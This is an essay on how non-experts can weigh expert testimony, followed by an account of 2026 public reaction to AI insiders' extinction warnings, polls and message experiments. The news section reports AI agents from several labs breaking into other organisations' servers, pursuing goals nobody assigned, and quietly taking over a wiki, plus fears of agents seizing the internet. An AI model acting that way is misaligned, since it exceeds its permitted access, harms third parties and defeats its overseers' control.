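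Interests are often the easiest of the five to find out about. Goldman cited a 1999 review of studies of new cancer drugs, in which 38% of the studies funded by nonprofit organisations reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those funded by drug companies. Companies may have chosen to fund studies of their most promising drugs, so bias may not explain the whole gap, but knowing who paid would still have been useful to a reader. Interests don't show that a claim is false, and they are less helpful when both experts have them, or when a whole field exaggerates its findings because its funding depends on them.

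Goldman thought track records might be the best evidence. Most people cannot assess a prediction made today that there will be a solar eclipse in Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but anyone there on the day can check it by looking up. If an astronomer's predictions keep coming true, people can infer that the astronomer knows something they don't, even if they never learn how the calculation works. Mechanics and doctors build track records in the same way when the car starts or the patient recovers.

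A good record can also be luck. If 1,000 people answer five yes-or-no questions by tossing a coin, about 31 of them will get all five right, and journalists will interview those 31. Luck is much less likely to explain a right answer when a question has many possible answers, such as which sequence of steps will land a spacecraft on the Moon. The bigger problem is that most people have no record to consult. Goldman pointed out that a juror cannot leave the courtroom to look up how often each witness has been right.

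### Anderson's test for citizens

The philosopher Elizabeth Anderson was more optimistic in *Democracy, Public Policy, and Lay Assessments of Scientific Testimony* (2011). She worried that technical policies might lack democratic legitimacy if citizens could not judge the science behind them. But she argued that citizens do not need to judge the science if they can reliably judge whether trustworthy experts agree about it.

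Her criteria cover expertise, honesty and what she called epistemic responsibility, which means answering to other people for one's claims. To judge expertise, she ranked people by how close they are to the question. From lowest to highest, the ranks are someone with no scientific training, someone with a general science degree, a scientist from another field, a trained specialist, and an active researcher whose work other specialists use. A famous physicist who talks about vaccines therefore ranks quite low.

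Signs of dishonesty include conflicts of interest, past fraud, and quoting opponents misleadingly. Signs of irresponsibility include avoiding peer review and repeating a refuted claim without responding to the refutation. This last sign improves on Goldman's advice about debates, because a reader can look for it in the written record, where being quick in argument matters less.

After applying these criteria, the citizen checks whether the remaining experts agree. Anderson tried the method on global warming and concluded that a person with an ordinary education and web access could use it.

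Climate change is a favourable case because it has an established field of specialists who largely agree. Specialists on AI catastrophe are much harder to identify, because someone can be near the top of Anderson's scale in machine learning and near the bottom in computer security, economics or politics. Some of her signs also take knowledge to apply, so an outsider may not be able to tell whether a scientist has ignored a refutation or reasonably declined to answer a bad argument.

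### How much each extra expert adds

Goldman and Anderson both give weight to agreement among experts, but Goldman showed that a second expert's agreement may add no further evidence.

Suppose a listener thinks a claim has a 10% chance of being true, or odds of 1 to 9. Suppose also that an expert would endorse the claim 60% of the time if it were true and 20% of the time if it were false. An endorsement is three times as likely if the claim is true, so hearing one multiplies the odds by 3. They become 3 to 9, a probability of 25%.

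If a second expert investigated separately and agrees, the odds triple again, to 9 to 9, or 50%. A third who does the same raises them to 27 to 9, or 75%. But if the second and third experts only repeat the first, they would have endorsed the claim whether or not the first expert was right. Their agreement then leaves the odds unchanged, and the probability stays at 25%.

Most real experts are somewhere between judging independently and copying. The second and third experts might each copy the first 80% of the time and otherwise judge for themselves. Once the first has endorsed the claim, each of them would endorse it 92% of the time if it is true (80% by copying, plus 60% of the remaining 20%) and 84% of the time if it is false. Each of their endorsements would then multiply the odds that the claim is true by only about 1.1.

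| How the second and third experts formed their opinions | Probability after all three endorse the claim |
|---|---|
| Independently | 75% |
| By copying the first expert 80% of the time | 29% |
| By always copying the first expert | 25% |

According to Goldman, given that one expert believes a claim, a second expert's agreement is extra evidence only if the second is more likely to believe the claim when it is true than when it is false. The second expert can meet this condition even if influenced by the first. If the second expert studies the first's argument, looks for objections the first missed and finds that none of them succeeds, the agreement counts, because the second expert might have caught a mistake.

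If a thousand people sign an open letter because they all found the same report convincing, their signatures may add little evidence beyond the report. A reader could learn more from three signatories who explain how they reached the conclusion, especially if they used different evidence or had previously disagreed. Open letters seldom include these explanations, although some signatories publish their reasons elsewhere.

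Experts' independence also matters in communities whose members train and fund one another. Goldman noted that two experts who never influence each other directly may still have the same teachers or admire the same leading figures. In such a community, a student learns from a researcher, wins a grant on that researcher's recommendation, and later reviews the next student's application. Even if everyone is honest and able, critics may find it harder to get a grant or a job. Part of AI safety research is like this, since many of its researchers have relied on a few funders and training programmes. AI companies are also like this, and their staff often own shares in them. Outsiders should therefore discount agreement within either group, whether its members are alarmed or reassuring.

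Agreement among an expert's followers can still be evidence, even if it should be discounted. In *When experts disagree* (2006), David Coady objected that Goldman's principle is not true in general and that Goldman's formal argument for it relies on an illegitimate assumption. One reason to doubt the principle is that followers may choose their leader well. If ten careful patients have each compared several surgeons and picked the same one, their choice is evidence about that surgeon, even if they now believe everything the surgeon tells them. In the calculation above, the listener already knew how reliable the first expert was, so the followers' choice could add nothing on that point.

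Goldman accepted that near-unanimous agreement among scientists who criticise one another's work can be good evidence. He objected mainly to siding with the larger group when experts are divided, because the smaller group may be more reliable and more independent.

### Fields that outsiders cannot test

Non-specialists can judge experts by their track record only if they can recognise good results. C. Thi Nguyen argues in *Cognitive Islands and Runaway Echo Chambers* that some fields have no such results for outsiders to check. Anyone can see whether an axe-thrower hits the target, and planes that stay in the air are good evidence for aeronautical engineering. But Nguyen cannot tell a good proof in number theory from machine-generated nonsense.

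A field without visible results can gain credibility from one that has them. Few people can assess particle physics, but nuclear engineers rely on it, and anyone can see that their reactors work. Nguyen calls a field a cognitive island if it has neither a test that outsiders can use nor a link to a field with such a test. His main candidates are morality and the arts. He also describes cognitive swamps, such as high finance before the mortgage crash, where tests exist but are so obscure that outsiders can be misled for years.

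On a cognitive island, people have to use their own judgement to choose experts. If their judgement is bad, they will choose bad experts, who will then confirm their mistakes. Nguyen calls this a runaway echo chamber, and it is worrying because people can end up in one without being lazy or dishonest. Listening to everyone equally is not a reliable solution. In computer simulations by Bert Baumgaertner, which Nguyen cites, this policy worked only if people's confidence matched their accuracy. Otherwise, it spread whichever beliefs people held most stubbornly.

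Forecasts of AI catastrophe are, at the least, hard for a non-specialist to judge. A working chatbot shows that its makers can build chatbots, but it would work equally well whether their forecasts of extinction were right or wrong. It therefore doesn't support those forecasts in the way that a working reactor supports particle physics, since the reactor would fail if the physics were badly wrong.

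Nguyen still sees a use for expert advice on an island. Few people are complete novices about morality, for example, and someone with partial knowledge can recognise a better judge. He describes an adviser who keeps raising arguments that Nguyen had not considered and, on reflection, finds better than his own. Similarly, a nurse or a programmer who reads about AI can test an expert on the part of the subject they know from work. An expert who makes careless mistakes there may well be careless elsewhere, though getting that part right is weaker evidence about the rest.

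### Why disclosure is not enough

The philosopher Onora O'Neill, in *What would it really take to 'rebuild trust'?* (2013), thinks the usual goal of increasing trust is mistaken, because more trust in dishonest people would make things worse. People need to trust only the trustworthy, and for that they need evidence of competence, honesty and reliability that they can understand and assess. Publishing a large amount of material doesn't necessarily give them that evidence.

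O'Neill gives the example of a shop that takes back socks if the customer doesn't like them. The customer learns nothing about how the shop makes or buys its socks. But any customer can understand that the shop has made itself vulnerable, because it will lose money if the socks are bad.

In her 2002 Reith Lectures for the BBC, O'Neill argued that disclosure can reduce honesty, because people who know that everything they write will become public may "massage the truth". A head teacher, for instance, may write a reference so bland that an employer learns nothing from it.

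Nguyen argues in *Transparency is Surveillance* that experts who must justify themselves to the public may invent reasons the public will accept, because outsiders often cannot follow their real ones. A paediatrician, for example, may sense at a glance that a baby is ill. Under closer supervision, experts may avoid actions they cannot easily explain, and they may eventually adopt the measure the public uses to judge them as their own goal.

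Nguyen's examples mostly involve simple numbers. For much of its existence, the website Charity Navigator rated charities largely on how little they spent on overheads, which pushed some to operate with too few staff. The US State Department judges countries' efforts against sex trafficking partly by arrests and convictions. A country that reduces trafficking by reducing poverty will have fewer traffickers to convict, so it can look less successful even though trafficking has fallen.

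These cases are a good argument against judging experts by one crude measure, but a weaker argument against letting anyone examine their work. Nguyen notes that one philosophy department can send its students' essays to another for assessment. The second department can understand the essays, and outsiders need only its verdict. This will not satisfy someone who thinks all philosophy is worthless, because both departments belong to the same field. Nguyen also accepts that intrusive scrutiny is justified when the stakes are high and there is good reason to suspect corruption.

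### Can openness mislead people?

Stephen John, in *Epistemic trust and the ethics of science communication* (2018), denies that scientists have any basic duty to be open, honest, sincere or transparent. He starts from how people learn from institutions such as the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research. Figdor writes in *Science Journalism and Epistemic Virtues in Science Communication* (2023) that John thinks the listener needs two premises: that the institution makes a claim because the claim meets scientific standards, and that anything meeting those standards deserves acceptance.

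Openness can undermine the first premise if people have a false picture of science. They may imagine, for example, that good scientists never defend a theory stubbornly, although a new theory often needs stubborn supporters until there is enough evidence to test it. When they see how scientists actually behave, they may conclude that something has gone wrong. In 2009, hackers released emails between climate scientists, and critics presented some blunt private remarks as proof of fraud. Several inquiries found no fraud, but by then the remarks had spread widely. John therefore thinks openness may destroy justified trust in the short term, even if it would improve the public's picture of science in the long term.

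John takes a similar view of uncertainty. He thinks honesty should be the default, but that a falsely precise figure may sometimes lead people to a true belief when a careful range would not. In a reply, Moore (2018) compares this attitude with that of American doctors surveyed in 1961, 90% of whom would have chosen not to tell patients that they had cancer. Some feared that patients would kill themselves, a fear Moore describes as unsubstantiated. When researchers repeated the survey in 1977, 97% of doctors preferred to tell patients.

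Openness can reduce trust. John's *Lying increases trust in science* (2025) argues that openness about good news increases trust while openness about bad news reduces it, because the public idealises science. It proposes correcting that idealised picture, not lying. In the vaccine experiment by Petersen and colleagues, however, people trusted health authorities more after reading open statements about a vaccine's drawbacks. The two findings may be compatible if people forgive flaws in a product more easily than flaws in scientists' own conduct.

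John's conclusion is harder to accept, because listeners cannot tell whether a false statement was made for their own good or for the speaker's. Once people know that an institution is willing to mislead them for their own good, they have less reason to believe anything it says. Figdor adds that scientific institutions compete for belief with companies, campaigners and news outlets, and that honesty and openness are especially important for institutions that people do not already defer to. That fits AI scientists better than climate scientists, given how poorly the public rates AI scientists' trustworthiness. Joshua Kelsall also rejects John's position in *The trust-based communicative obligations of expert authorities*.

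### The risks of doing one's own research

All these checks require some investigation, and Neil Levy doubts that lay people should do much of it. His *It's Our Epistemic Environment, Not Our Attitude Toward Truth, That Matters* argues that people with false beliefs usually had reasonable grounds for trusting some sources over others, so the remedy is a better information environment rather than more respect for truth. His *Do your own research!* (2022) argues that lay people who investigate expert topics are more likely to lose knowledge than to gain it. They lack the background to spot a misleading argument, and a little reading can make them feel that they have it. Levy still thinks they should read about such topics to understand them better, provided they don't expect to overturn the experts' view.

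In *Online searches to evaluate misinformation can increase its perceived veracity* (2024), Kevin Aslett and colleagues asked Americans to judge recent news articles, some of them false. Searching online increased belief in false articles in all five of their experiments. In one, people who were encouraged to search were 19% more likely to rate a false article as true than people who were not.

The search results themselves seem to be the cause, since the effect was concentrated among people whose search engines returned low-quality results. Of the searches that used a false article's headline or web address, 77% returned at least one unreliable news site in the first ten results, compared with 21% of other searches. A false story often has its own terms, and in the first days the only people using those terms may be the ones spreading the story.

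Professional fact-checkers evaluate an unfamiliar website by checking other sources. In *Lateral Reading and the Nature of Expertise* (2019), Sam Wineburg and Sarah McGrew watched 10 fact-checkers, 10 historians and 25 Stanford students evaluate websites. One task was to compare the sites of the American Academy of Pediatrics, the main professional body for American paediatricians, and the American College of Pediatricians, a small group that broke away from it over adoption by same-sex couples. Both sites looked professional. Most of the students judged the College more reliable, and many of the historians thought both were fine. The fact-checkers soon left both sites to look up what others had written about the two organisations, and all chose the Academy.

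Wineburg and McGrew called the fact-checkers' method lateral reading because it meant opening new tabs across the screen instead of reading down the page. The historians were experts in judging documents, but they focused on the document itself, which its author controls.

People can learn the technique fairly quickly. In a later study of 499 high school students, Wineburg and colleagues found that those who had six lessons in lateral reading became significantly better at judging online sources than those who had their usual classes. Folco Panizza and colleagues tested a much briefer intervention in *Lateral reading and monetary incentives to spot disinformation about science* (2022). In two experiments with 5,387 people, they showed some participants a pop-up that advised them to check other websites and look past the first search results. The pop-up improved accuracy when participants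 did not know the source of the information, but not when they did.

These results don't contradict the search experiments, because the readers were looking for different information. Aslett's participants were trying to find out whether a new story was true, and there may have been little reliable material about it. Lateral readers check who is behind a source, and there is often older and better material about that. Lateral reading therefore works less well on a new organisation or an unknown researcher. It also cannot settle a dispute between two reputable scientists, since looking them up will show that both are reputable.

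### Checks that are within reach

Suppose a newspaper quotes a professor who says that AI will probably kill everyone within ten years, and an executive who calls this nonsense. In an hour, a reader can find out who employs and funds each of them, whether the executive owns shares in an AI company, and whether the professor's research is close to the question. The reader can also look for AI predictions that either of them made for a specific date and see which came true. If someone has published a detailed criticism of the professor's argument, the reader can at least see whether the professor replied.

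The reader cannot tell in an hour, or perhaps at all, whether the technical argument is sound. The reader also cannot measure how independently the professor's colleagues reached their views, or detect a bias that affects the whole field. Those checks require people with more time, training and access.

An hour of checking is therefore much better for exposing a bad source than for choosing between two good ones. The reader might find that the executive has dismissed three earlier warnings that proved correct, or that the professor predicted disaster for a year that passed safely. If both have decent records and no serious conflicts of interest, the question is probably open, and neither speaker's confidence is a good reason to treat it as settled.

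## How has the public received warnings from inside the AI industry?

In September 2026, several people who build advanced AI warned publicly that it might escape human control or even kill everyone. In polls soon afterward, most Americans said they were worried, and most said they had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies.

### From the July break-ins to a White House accord

In July, OpenAI disclosed that its models had hacked into the servers of Hugging Face, an AI startup. Days later, Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had hacked into three other organisations during testing, and Meta reported a similar case in early August. *New warnings about the risks of AI to humanity* (Veiga, 2026), an Associated Press article, reports that some observers pointed out that people had switched off some of the safeguards in the OpenAI and Anthropic cases. *AI Agents Are Not Going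 “Rogue”* (Moody, 2026), published in Techdirt, objects to headlines about "rogue" AI because they treat software as a person and obscure other issues. METR investigated the Hugging Face attack without payment from OpenAI, so outsiders did not have to rely entirely on the company's account.

On 8 September, Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher who had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic, announced on X that he was resigning and leaving the industry. He wrote that the two companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". Superintelligence means AI that far exceeds human abilities. Coxon estimated a 10% chance that AI would cause human extinction within a decade. His posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026).

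Stanciuc (2026) explains in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* that Coxon's argument was more specific than the headlines suggested. Coxon thought the companies' safety work was inadequate under so much competitive pressure, though he did not call it fake. He thought researchers who saw the danger carried on because they expected a competitor to move faster if they stopped. He also thought private companies should not make such a decision alone.

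Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on alignment (making AI systems act as people intend), replied the next day that Coxon was correct. He put the chance that AI would kill everyone within a decade at more than 10%. He believed Anthropic was trying its best, but wrote that "we do not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence".

On 12 September, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for a slowdown, giving two reasons in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). The first was that AI had advanced much faster since about the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build its successors. The second was that in the Hugging Face attack, a large group of AI agents had pursued a goal that nobody had given them. The attack did little damage, but he worried that within 6 to 12 months a more capable group with similar faults could take over the internet through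 a network of hijacked computers.

Amodei proposed three steps. First, each leading company would give outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have. Anthropic committed to doing this whether or not others followed. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of development, with help from governments where the law made this difficult. Finally, democratic governments would try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones. Amodei did not propose halting the training of new models. Elon Musk and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, publicly agreed with him. Altman wrote that development "should be slower than it otherwise could be", according to ABC7's *New warnings about the risks of AI to humanity* (2026). In *Anthropic's AI apocalypse warning is much too weak*, the columnist Parmy Olson (2026) argued that Amodei had not gone nearly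 far enough, and noted his admission that researchers understand only "a tiny fraction" of what happens inside their models.

Politicians were divided. Bernie Sanders, an independent senator, had already promised a bill to pause AI development and ban superintelligence. President Trump said on 13 September that "negative forces" were "bringing up things that won't happen", and that he did not want to lose America's lead over China (Superville and Tang, 2026, *Trump downplays the need to check AI development*). Mike Johnson, the Republican speaker of the House of Representatives, wanted some safety measures but no panic, and Hakeem Jeffries, the leader of the House Democrats, called for decisive action to slow development, but neither proposed concrete steps. David Sacks, a technology investor who co-chairs a White House advisory council, told the company leaders that they could simply agree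 not to build superintelligence. The next day Trump said that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong, smart president (Scribner, 2026, *Trump says a strong, smart president is the only "guardrail" AI needs*).

On 29 September, Trump and the leaders of six AI companies signed an accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). The accord includes independent audits but is not legally binding, according to *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord* (Kanchwala, 2026). Basu summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves" (2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). A few days later, Trump rejected calls to work with China on AI safety, according to The Star (2026, *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety*).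 But Amodei praised the White House for steps towards a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents (2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*).

### What Americans told pollsters

Public First polled 2,064 American adults online for Politico from 13 to 15 September, just after Amodei's essay appeared. The margin of error was 2.2 percentage points, according to The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026). Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a national poll of adults, released on 30 September.

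| Poll | Subject of the question | Answers |
|---|---|---|
| Politico | Risk that advanced AI could destroy humanity | 17% almost certain, 20% significant, 26% moderate |
| Politico | Pause AI because it is "good enough", or continue for the benefits | 48% pause, 31% continue |
| Politico | Why AI leaders warn that AI could kill humanity | About half said they believe it, 26% said marketing |
| Quinnipiac University Poll | Concern that future AI could potentially threaten human survival | 38% very, 35% somewhat, 14% not so, 11% not at all |
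| Quinnipiac University Poll | Which is more worrying | 52% people using AI to do harm, 33% AI agents acting on their own |
| Quinnipiac University Poll | Trust in the leaders of AI companies | 3% a lot, 21% some, 29% not so much, 45% none |
| Quinnipiac University Poll | Requiring companies to meet independent safety standards, even if this slows development | 86% support, 9% oppose |

In the Quinnipiac poll, 73% were at least somewhat concerned about human survival and 74% had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. At least 47% of respondents must therefore have been both concerned and distrustful. These people are probably not worried just because the leaders told them to be. They may trust someone else, such as an academic or a former employee, or they may be worried partly because they distrust the people in charge.

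Many people also seem to distinguish sincerity from trustworthiness. If both polls are roughly right, at least about a quarter of Americans don't trust AI leaders but think they believe their own warnings. Holding both views is reasonable, since a sincere person can be careless or wrong.

Even someone who thinks the chance of extinction is only 1% could honestly answer the survival question by saying they are "somewhat concerned" that AI "could potentially" threaten human survival. By contrast, the 17% who told Politico that destruction was almost certain were far more pessimistic than Coxon or Hubinger, though the insiders' estimates covered only ten years.

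Support for a pause depends on the alternatives pollsters offer. When Politico asked people to choose between pausing and continuing, 48% chose a pause. When Quinnipiac gave four options, only 30% wanted to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety, while 47% preferred to slow down. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), published on 18 September, also reported that Americans wanted to slow development but not stop it. It found that most Americans worry about AI models acting on their own to harm people.

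Support for independent standards was high, at 86%, but the question did not specify who would set them or what people might lose through delay, such as earlier medical treatments. The standards in the question were also mandatory, whereas the White House accord is voluntary.

Voters' views differed only modestly by party. In the Politico poll, 70% of people who voted for Kamala Harris in 2024 saw at least a moderate risk to humanity, compared with 60% of Trump voters. Trump's dismissal of the warnings had evidently not convinced most of his voters by mid-September.

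### Distrust before the warnings

Americans' negative views of AI predate September. In March, Axios' *AI CEOs are scaring America* cited an NBC News poll of 1,000 voters in which only 26% viewed AI positively. Euronews' *AI has failed to win people's trust* (20 August 2026) reported that surveys in Europe and America had found that people distrusted the executives promoting AI as well as the technology.

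The public had doubts about AI scientists too. Walter and colleagues compared how US adults saw AI scientists, climate scientists and scientists in general on five factors: credibility (whether they are competent and honest), prudence (whether they take care over the effects of their work), unbiasedness (whether they keep their own preferences out of their conclusions), self-correction (whether they find and fix mistakes) and benefit (whether their work helps people).

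Overall, people viewed AI scientists the most negatively of the three groups. The difference came mainly from one part of the prudence factor, the belief that AI science is causing unintended consequences. Someone who thinks AI scientists are clever and their products useful can still rate them poorly on this point if the products keep doing things nobody planned. The July break-ins are a clear example of such behavior, but they happened after the survey, so they cannot explain its results.

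Unfamiliarity does not seem to explain the low ratings either. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *AI Perceived More Negatively than Climate Science or Science in General* found that the ratings did not significantly improve between 2024 and 2025, although AI became more common in everyday life. Political ideology and media habits predicted people's views of AI science much less well than their views of climate science. Dror Walter, the lead author, concluded that AI had not become a partisan issue in the United States, "at least not yet".

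When an AI company's chief executive warns that its technology may cause unintended disasters, he confirms what the public already suspected about the whole field. People may therefore believe the warning and trust the company less because of it.

### Why the polls cannot show what the warnings did

A single poll cannot show whether the warnings caused the concern, because it cannot show how people would have answered without them. By mid-September, people who followed the news might have been influenced by the July break-ins, Coxon's resignation, Amodei's essay and Trump's reply, all within about two months. Many Americans were also angry about data centres that take up farmland and water and push up electricity bills.

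In Britain, YouGov's *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI* reported growing worry after a week of warnings, but worry could already have been rising. Asking people whether they had heard the warnings would not show whether the warnings caused the increase, because people who were already worried about AI were probably more likely to read and share them.

A Quinnipiac poll suggests that the warnings had little effect on general attitudes. In September, 53% of respondents thought AI would do more harm than good in their daily lives, little changed from March. But because the question was about daily life, people could have become much more afraid of extinction without changing their answers.

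### Is it marketing?

Commentators have offered four main explanations for the insiders' warnings: marketing, deflection of blame, the influence of a shared subculture, and sincere alarm. More than one could apply to the same person. Any of them could lead someone to make the same frightening statement, so the useful evidence is what else the speakers say and do.

The marketing explanation is that a warning also advertises the product. If AI is powerful enough to threaten humanity, it must be worth a lot of money, and perhaps only a few careful companies should build it. Axios called this an effective message for raising funds but a scary one for consumers. Anthropic raised $30 billion in February 2026, and both it and OpenAI were preparing to sell shares to the public when Coxon resigned. Quartz said Amodei's earlier essay about AI's dangers, *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), also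 read as a "positioning statement".

This explanation would be more plausible if companies issued their warnings mainly before product launches and funding rounds, or told investors in private that the danger was small, and less plausible if the warnings began before the speakers had anything to sell or drove customers away. Amodei says he began working on AI's risks in 2016, long before he helped found Anthropic. In 2023, he and Altman signed a statement that compared the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war, but by then both ran AI companies. Several chief executives privately told Axios they feared a movement to ban AI, which suggests they saw public alarm as bad for business.

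Some people also suspect that large companies want regulations that their smaller rivals cannot afford to follow. One way to judge this is to ask whom the proposed rules would hurt. Amodei's proposals would put outside evaluators inside Anthropic, but also inside its leading competitors. He also wants to keep the export controls that restrict China's AI industry, which would help American companies whatever his reasons for supporting them.

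### Is it a way to avoid blame?

The computer scientist Cal Newport made this accusation in a New York Times essay, which Ara (2026) republished the day after Coxon resigned. He argued that AI leaders present themselves as reluctant "stewards" of an inevitable technology, and that this helps them escape responsibility for the harm their products already do. He wrote that if Ford's cars started catching fire, nobody would let its chief executive change the subject to society's lack of preparation for flying cars.

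The best evidence for or against Newport's accusation is how a company deals with its own failures. Moody reported in Techdirt that OpenAI seemed to have known for months that its agents had taken over an old German-language wiki, but had not disclosed it. Such delays support the accusation, while reporting failures promptly and paying for the damage would be evidence against it.

Amodei acknowledged that Anthropic had had incidents similar to the one at Hugging Face, though less severe, and urged every leading company to act as if that attack had been its own. That is hard to reconcile with simple blame-shifting. However, the second and third steps of his plan depend on other companies and governments, so Anthropic could blame them if nothing happened. Sacks replied that the companies could just stop. This is a fair challenge to each company's own choices, but a joint slowdown may be harder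 if, as Amodei says, some forms of coordination face legal obstacles.

### Is it the influence of a subculture?

Newport himself put more weight on the insiders' intellectual background. The rationalists formed as a community around the writings of Eliezer Yudkowsky, who came to see uncontrolled superintelligence as the gravest threat to humanity. Yudkowsky introduced two founders of DeepMind, now Google's AI laboratory, to its first major investor. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, reportedly led a weekly reading group on his work. Newport concluded that AI leaders who make alarming statements may just be repeating what people around them have long taken for granted, rather than reporting alarming evidence they have discovered.

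Newport supported this by pointing to Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, who has few ties to the rationalists and calls science-fiction talk about AI unhelpful, and to Chinese attitudes, which he described as more moderate. But Nvidia sells chips to AI companies, so Huang has his own reasons to reassure people, and China's leader, Xi Jinping, warned in July that AI must not evade human control. In 1951, decades before the rationalists existed, the mathematician Alan Turing predicted that machines would eventually take control. People can therefore arrive at this fear without the rationalists, although today's insiders may still have got it from them.

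A stronger test would be whether researchers with no such ties reach similar conclusions from the same evidence. Surveys of AI researchers can partly answer this. It would also help to know whether insiders change their minds when the evidence changes. Amodei writes that the idea of a pause made little sense in 2023, but that events in recent months persuaded him to support slowing down. In January, he criticised people who think about AI risk in a "quasi-religious way". These are signs of independent thought, but someone already convinced of the danger might also have found the recent events persuasive.

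The warnings could be true even if Newport is right. His explanation would mainly mean that agreement among insiders should count for less, for the reason Goldman gave about experts who share the same teachers.

### Is it sincere alarm?

Coxon quit his job and left the industry, and he denied that his warning was a "marketing stunt". Hubinger said publicly that his employer had no plan for the central problem in his field, while that employer was preparing to sell shares. Both men acted against their own interests, which is evidence of sincerity because people have less reason to do that for a warning they do not believe.

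Insiders' sacrifices are better evidence when outsiders can see their full extent. It would help to know whether Coxon kept any shares in his former employers and whether he later earned money from his fame. Amodei says Anthropic has often given up revenue or part of its lead to follow its mission. Figures for delayed releases and refused contracts would make this claim easier to judge. By November, the company had begun working with the outside evaluators he had promised. That commitment is more informative if the evaluators are free to publish bad news, because the company then risks more.

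Critics often ask why anyone who believed AI might kill everyone would keep building it. It is a good question, but such a person may sincerely think that if the careful companies stopped, a more reckless one would take the lead. That argument is also convenient for someone who wants to stay rich and important. It would be more credible if the speaker had said in advance what would make them stop, and then stopped when it happened.

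People who dismiss the warnings have motives too. Sacks invests in technology and advises an administration that wants to beat China. Trump's assurance that the predicted harms "won't happen" is also a forecast and needs evidence as much as Amodei's does. Commentators who attack the industry, or who think its warnings are too mild, may gain readers by doing so. The minister who gave his daughter a beefburger in 1990 to show that British beef was safe was apparently sincere, but he was wrong about the risk, so knowing people's motives doesn't show who is right about the danger.

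## What have experiments on AI risk messages found?

Randomised experiments can test whether a warning makes people more worried about AI, which polls could not do for the insiders' warnings to Americans in September 2026. Most experiments so far have found that people become somewhat more worried after reading a warning about AI. Few tested whether readers also became better at judging the warning.

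### Does talk of extinction distract from present harms?

Some critics object to extinction warnings because they think these distract from the harm AI already does. Nature's editors made this argument in an editorial, quoted in *Big bang, low bar*, that called for people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday".

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested whether warnings of AI catastrophe draw attention away from present harms. They ran three preregistered experiments with 10,800 people. The participants lived in the United States and Britain, according to the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*. They saw news headlines about AI's catastrophic risks, its immediate problems, such as discrimination, or its potential benefits. The headlines about catastrophe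 made people more concerned about catastrophe but no less concerned about present harms, which still worried them much more.

The samples were large, so the result is probably right about what individuals feel just after reading a headline. But the critics were also worried about what newspapers cover and what governments work on. A person can worry about two issues at once more easily than a government can work on both, so politicians could still be distracted without a survey of the public detecting it.

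### Fear, hope and vivid stories

For a master's dissertation at the University of Oxford, Johanna randomly assigned 1,200 Americans to a control group or one of three groups that each read a different article. All three articles explained that future AI could cause a catastrophe through misuse or loss of control. One focused on the danger, one on promising efforts to reduce it, and one moved from fear to hope.

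The frightening article raised people's sense of risk the most. About 9% of its readers rated the existential risk "extremely high", compared with 2% of the control group. The article also had the strongest effect on support for a six-month pause in AI development. However, readers found it less credible, as was the case with the persuasive text about nuclear power.

All three articles increased support for a federal AI regulator. According to a summary posted with the results, the hopeful article increased support the most, but the differences between the articles were not statistically significant. The study also used only one article for each tone, so something other than tone may explain the differences. Johanna warned that the study tested too many things without firm hypotheses.

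Stories about a single victim also seem to raise concern more than statistics do. In an experiment with 1,794 people in the United States, Britain and Australia, participants read a short text about an AI harm, such as a deepfake or a harmful chatbot. Some read about one person harmed, and others read figures on the scale of the problem. Both versions increased concern, but the personal stories increased it more, apparently because readers found them more vivid. The most compelling story, about the victim of a nerve agent designed by AI, was the only one that did not come from a real news report, so the extra concern was not due to better evidence.

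Vivid stories may have less effect on what people are willing to do. In a climate experiment, *AI-Generated Letters from the Future* (2026), parents who read a letter from an imagined future person or child were not significantly more likely to support climate policies or donate than parents who read plain facts.

Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, tested whether describing AI in human terms changes people's views of it. They gave 718 Americans one of two versions of a neutral explanation of chatbots or recommendation systems, seven or eight pages long. For example, one version said that nobody understands how the models "think", while the other said that nobody understands the mechanisms behind them. The wording made little or no difference to people's views.

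Another 97 people read what Hou and colleagues called the "Doomsday" packet, a set of excerpts from three published articles about catastrophic risks and other major harms. Afterwards, they saw AI's effect on society less favourably and had less confidence that testing can make AI safe. The evidence for a change in confidence was strong, with the data fitting a change about 37 times better than no change. The evidence was inconclusive on whether the packet changed their views about humans losing control of AI, which is central to most warnings about extinction.

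Hou and colleagues compared these 97 people's answers after the reading only with their answers before it. The questions about safety testing were different the second time, and everyone got the two sets in the same order, so the change in questions, rather than the reading, may have led to more doubtful answers. The question about AI's effect on society was the same both times, so that result is more reliable.

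### Who delivers the message

Most Americans have little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, so a warning about AI might work better when it comes from someone else. There is little good evidence on whether it does.

The most suggestive result comes from the consultancy Engagious, whose *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes two rounds of focus groups in July and August. Participants turned a dial to show how they felt about a script as they heard it. The first script argued that people should worry about catastrophe because Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei had warned about it. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. For the second round, Engagious replaced the three men's warnings with an account of how OpenAI's models had broken into Hugging Face. Most participants had not heard of the incident, many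 were horrified, and catastrophic risks no longer seemed like fearmongering to them.

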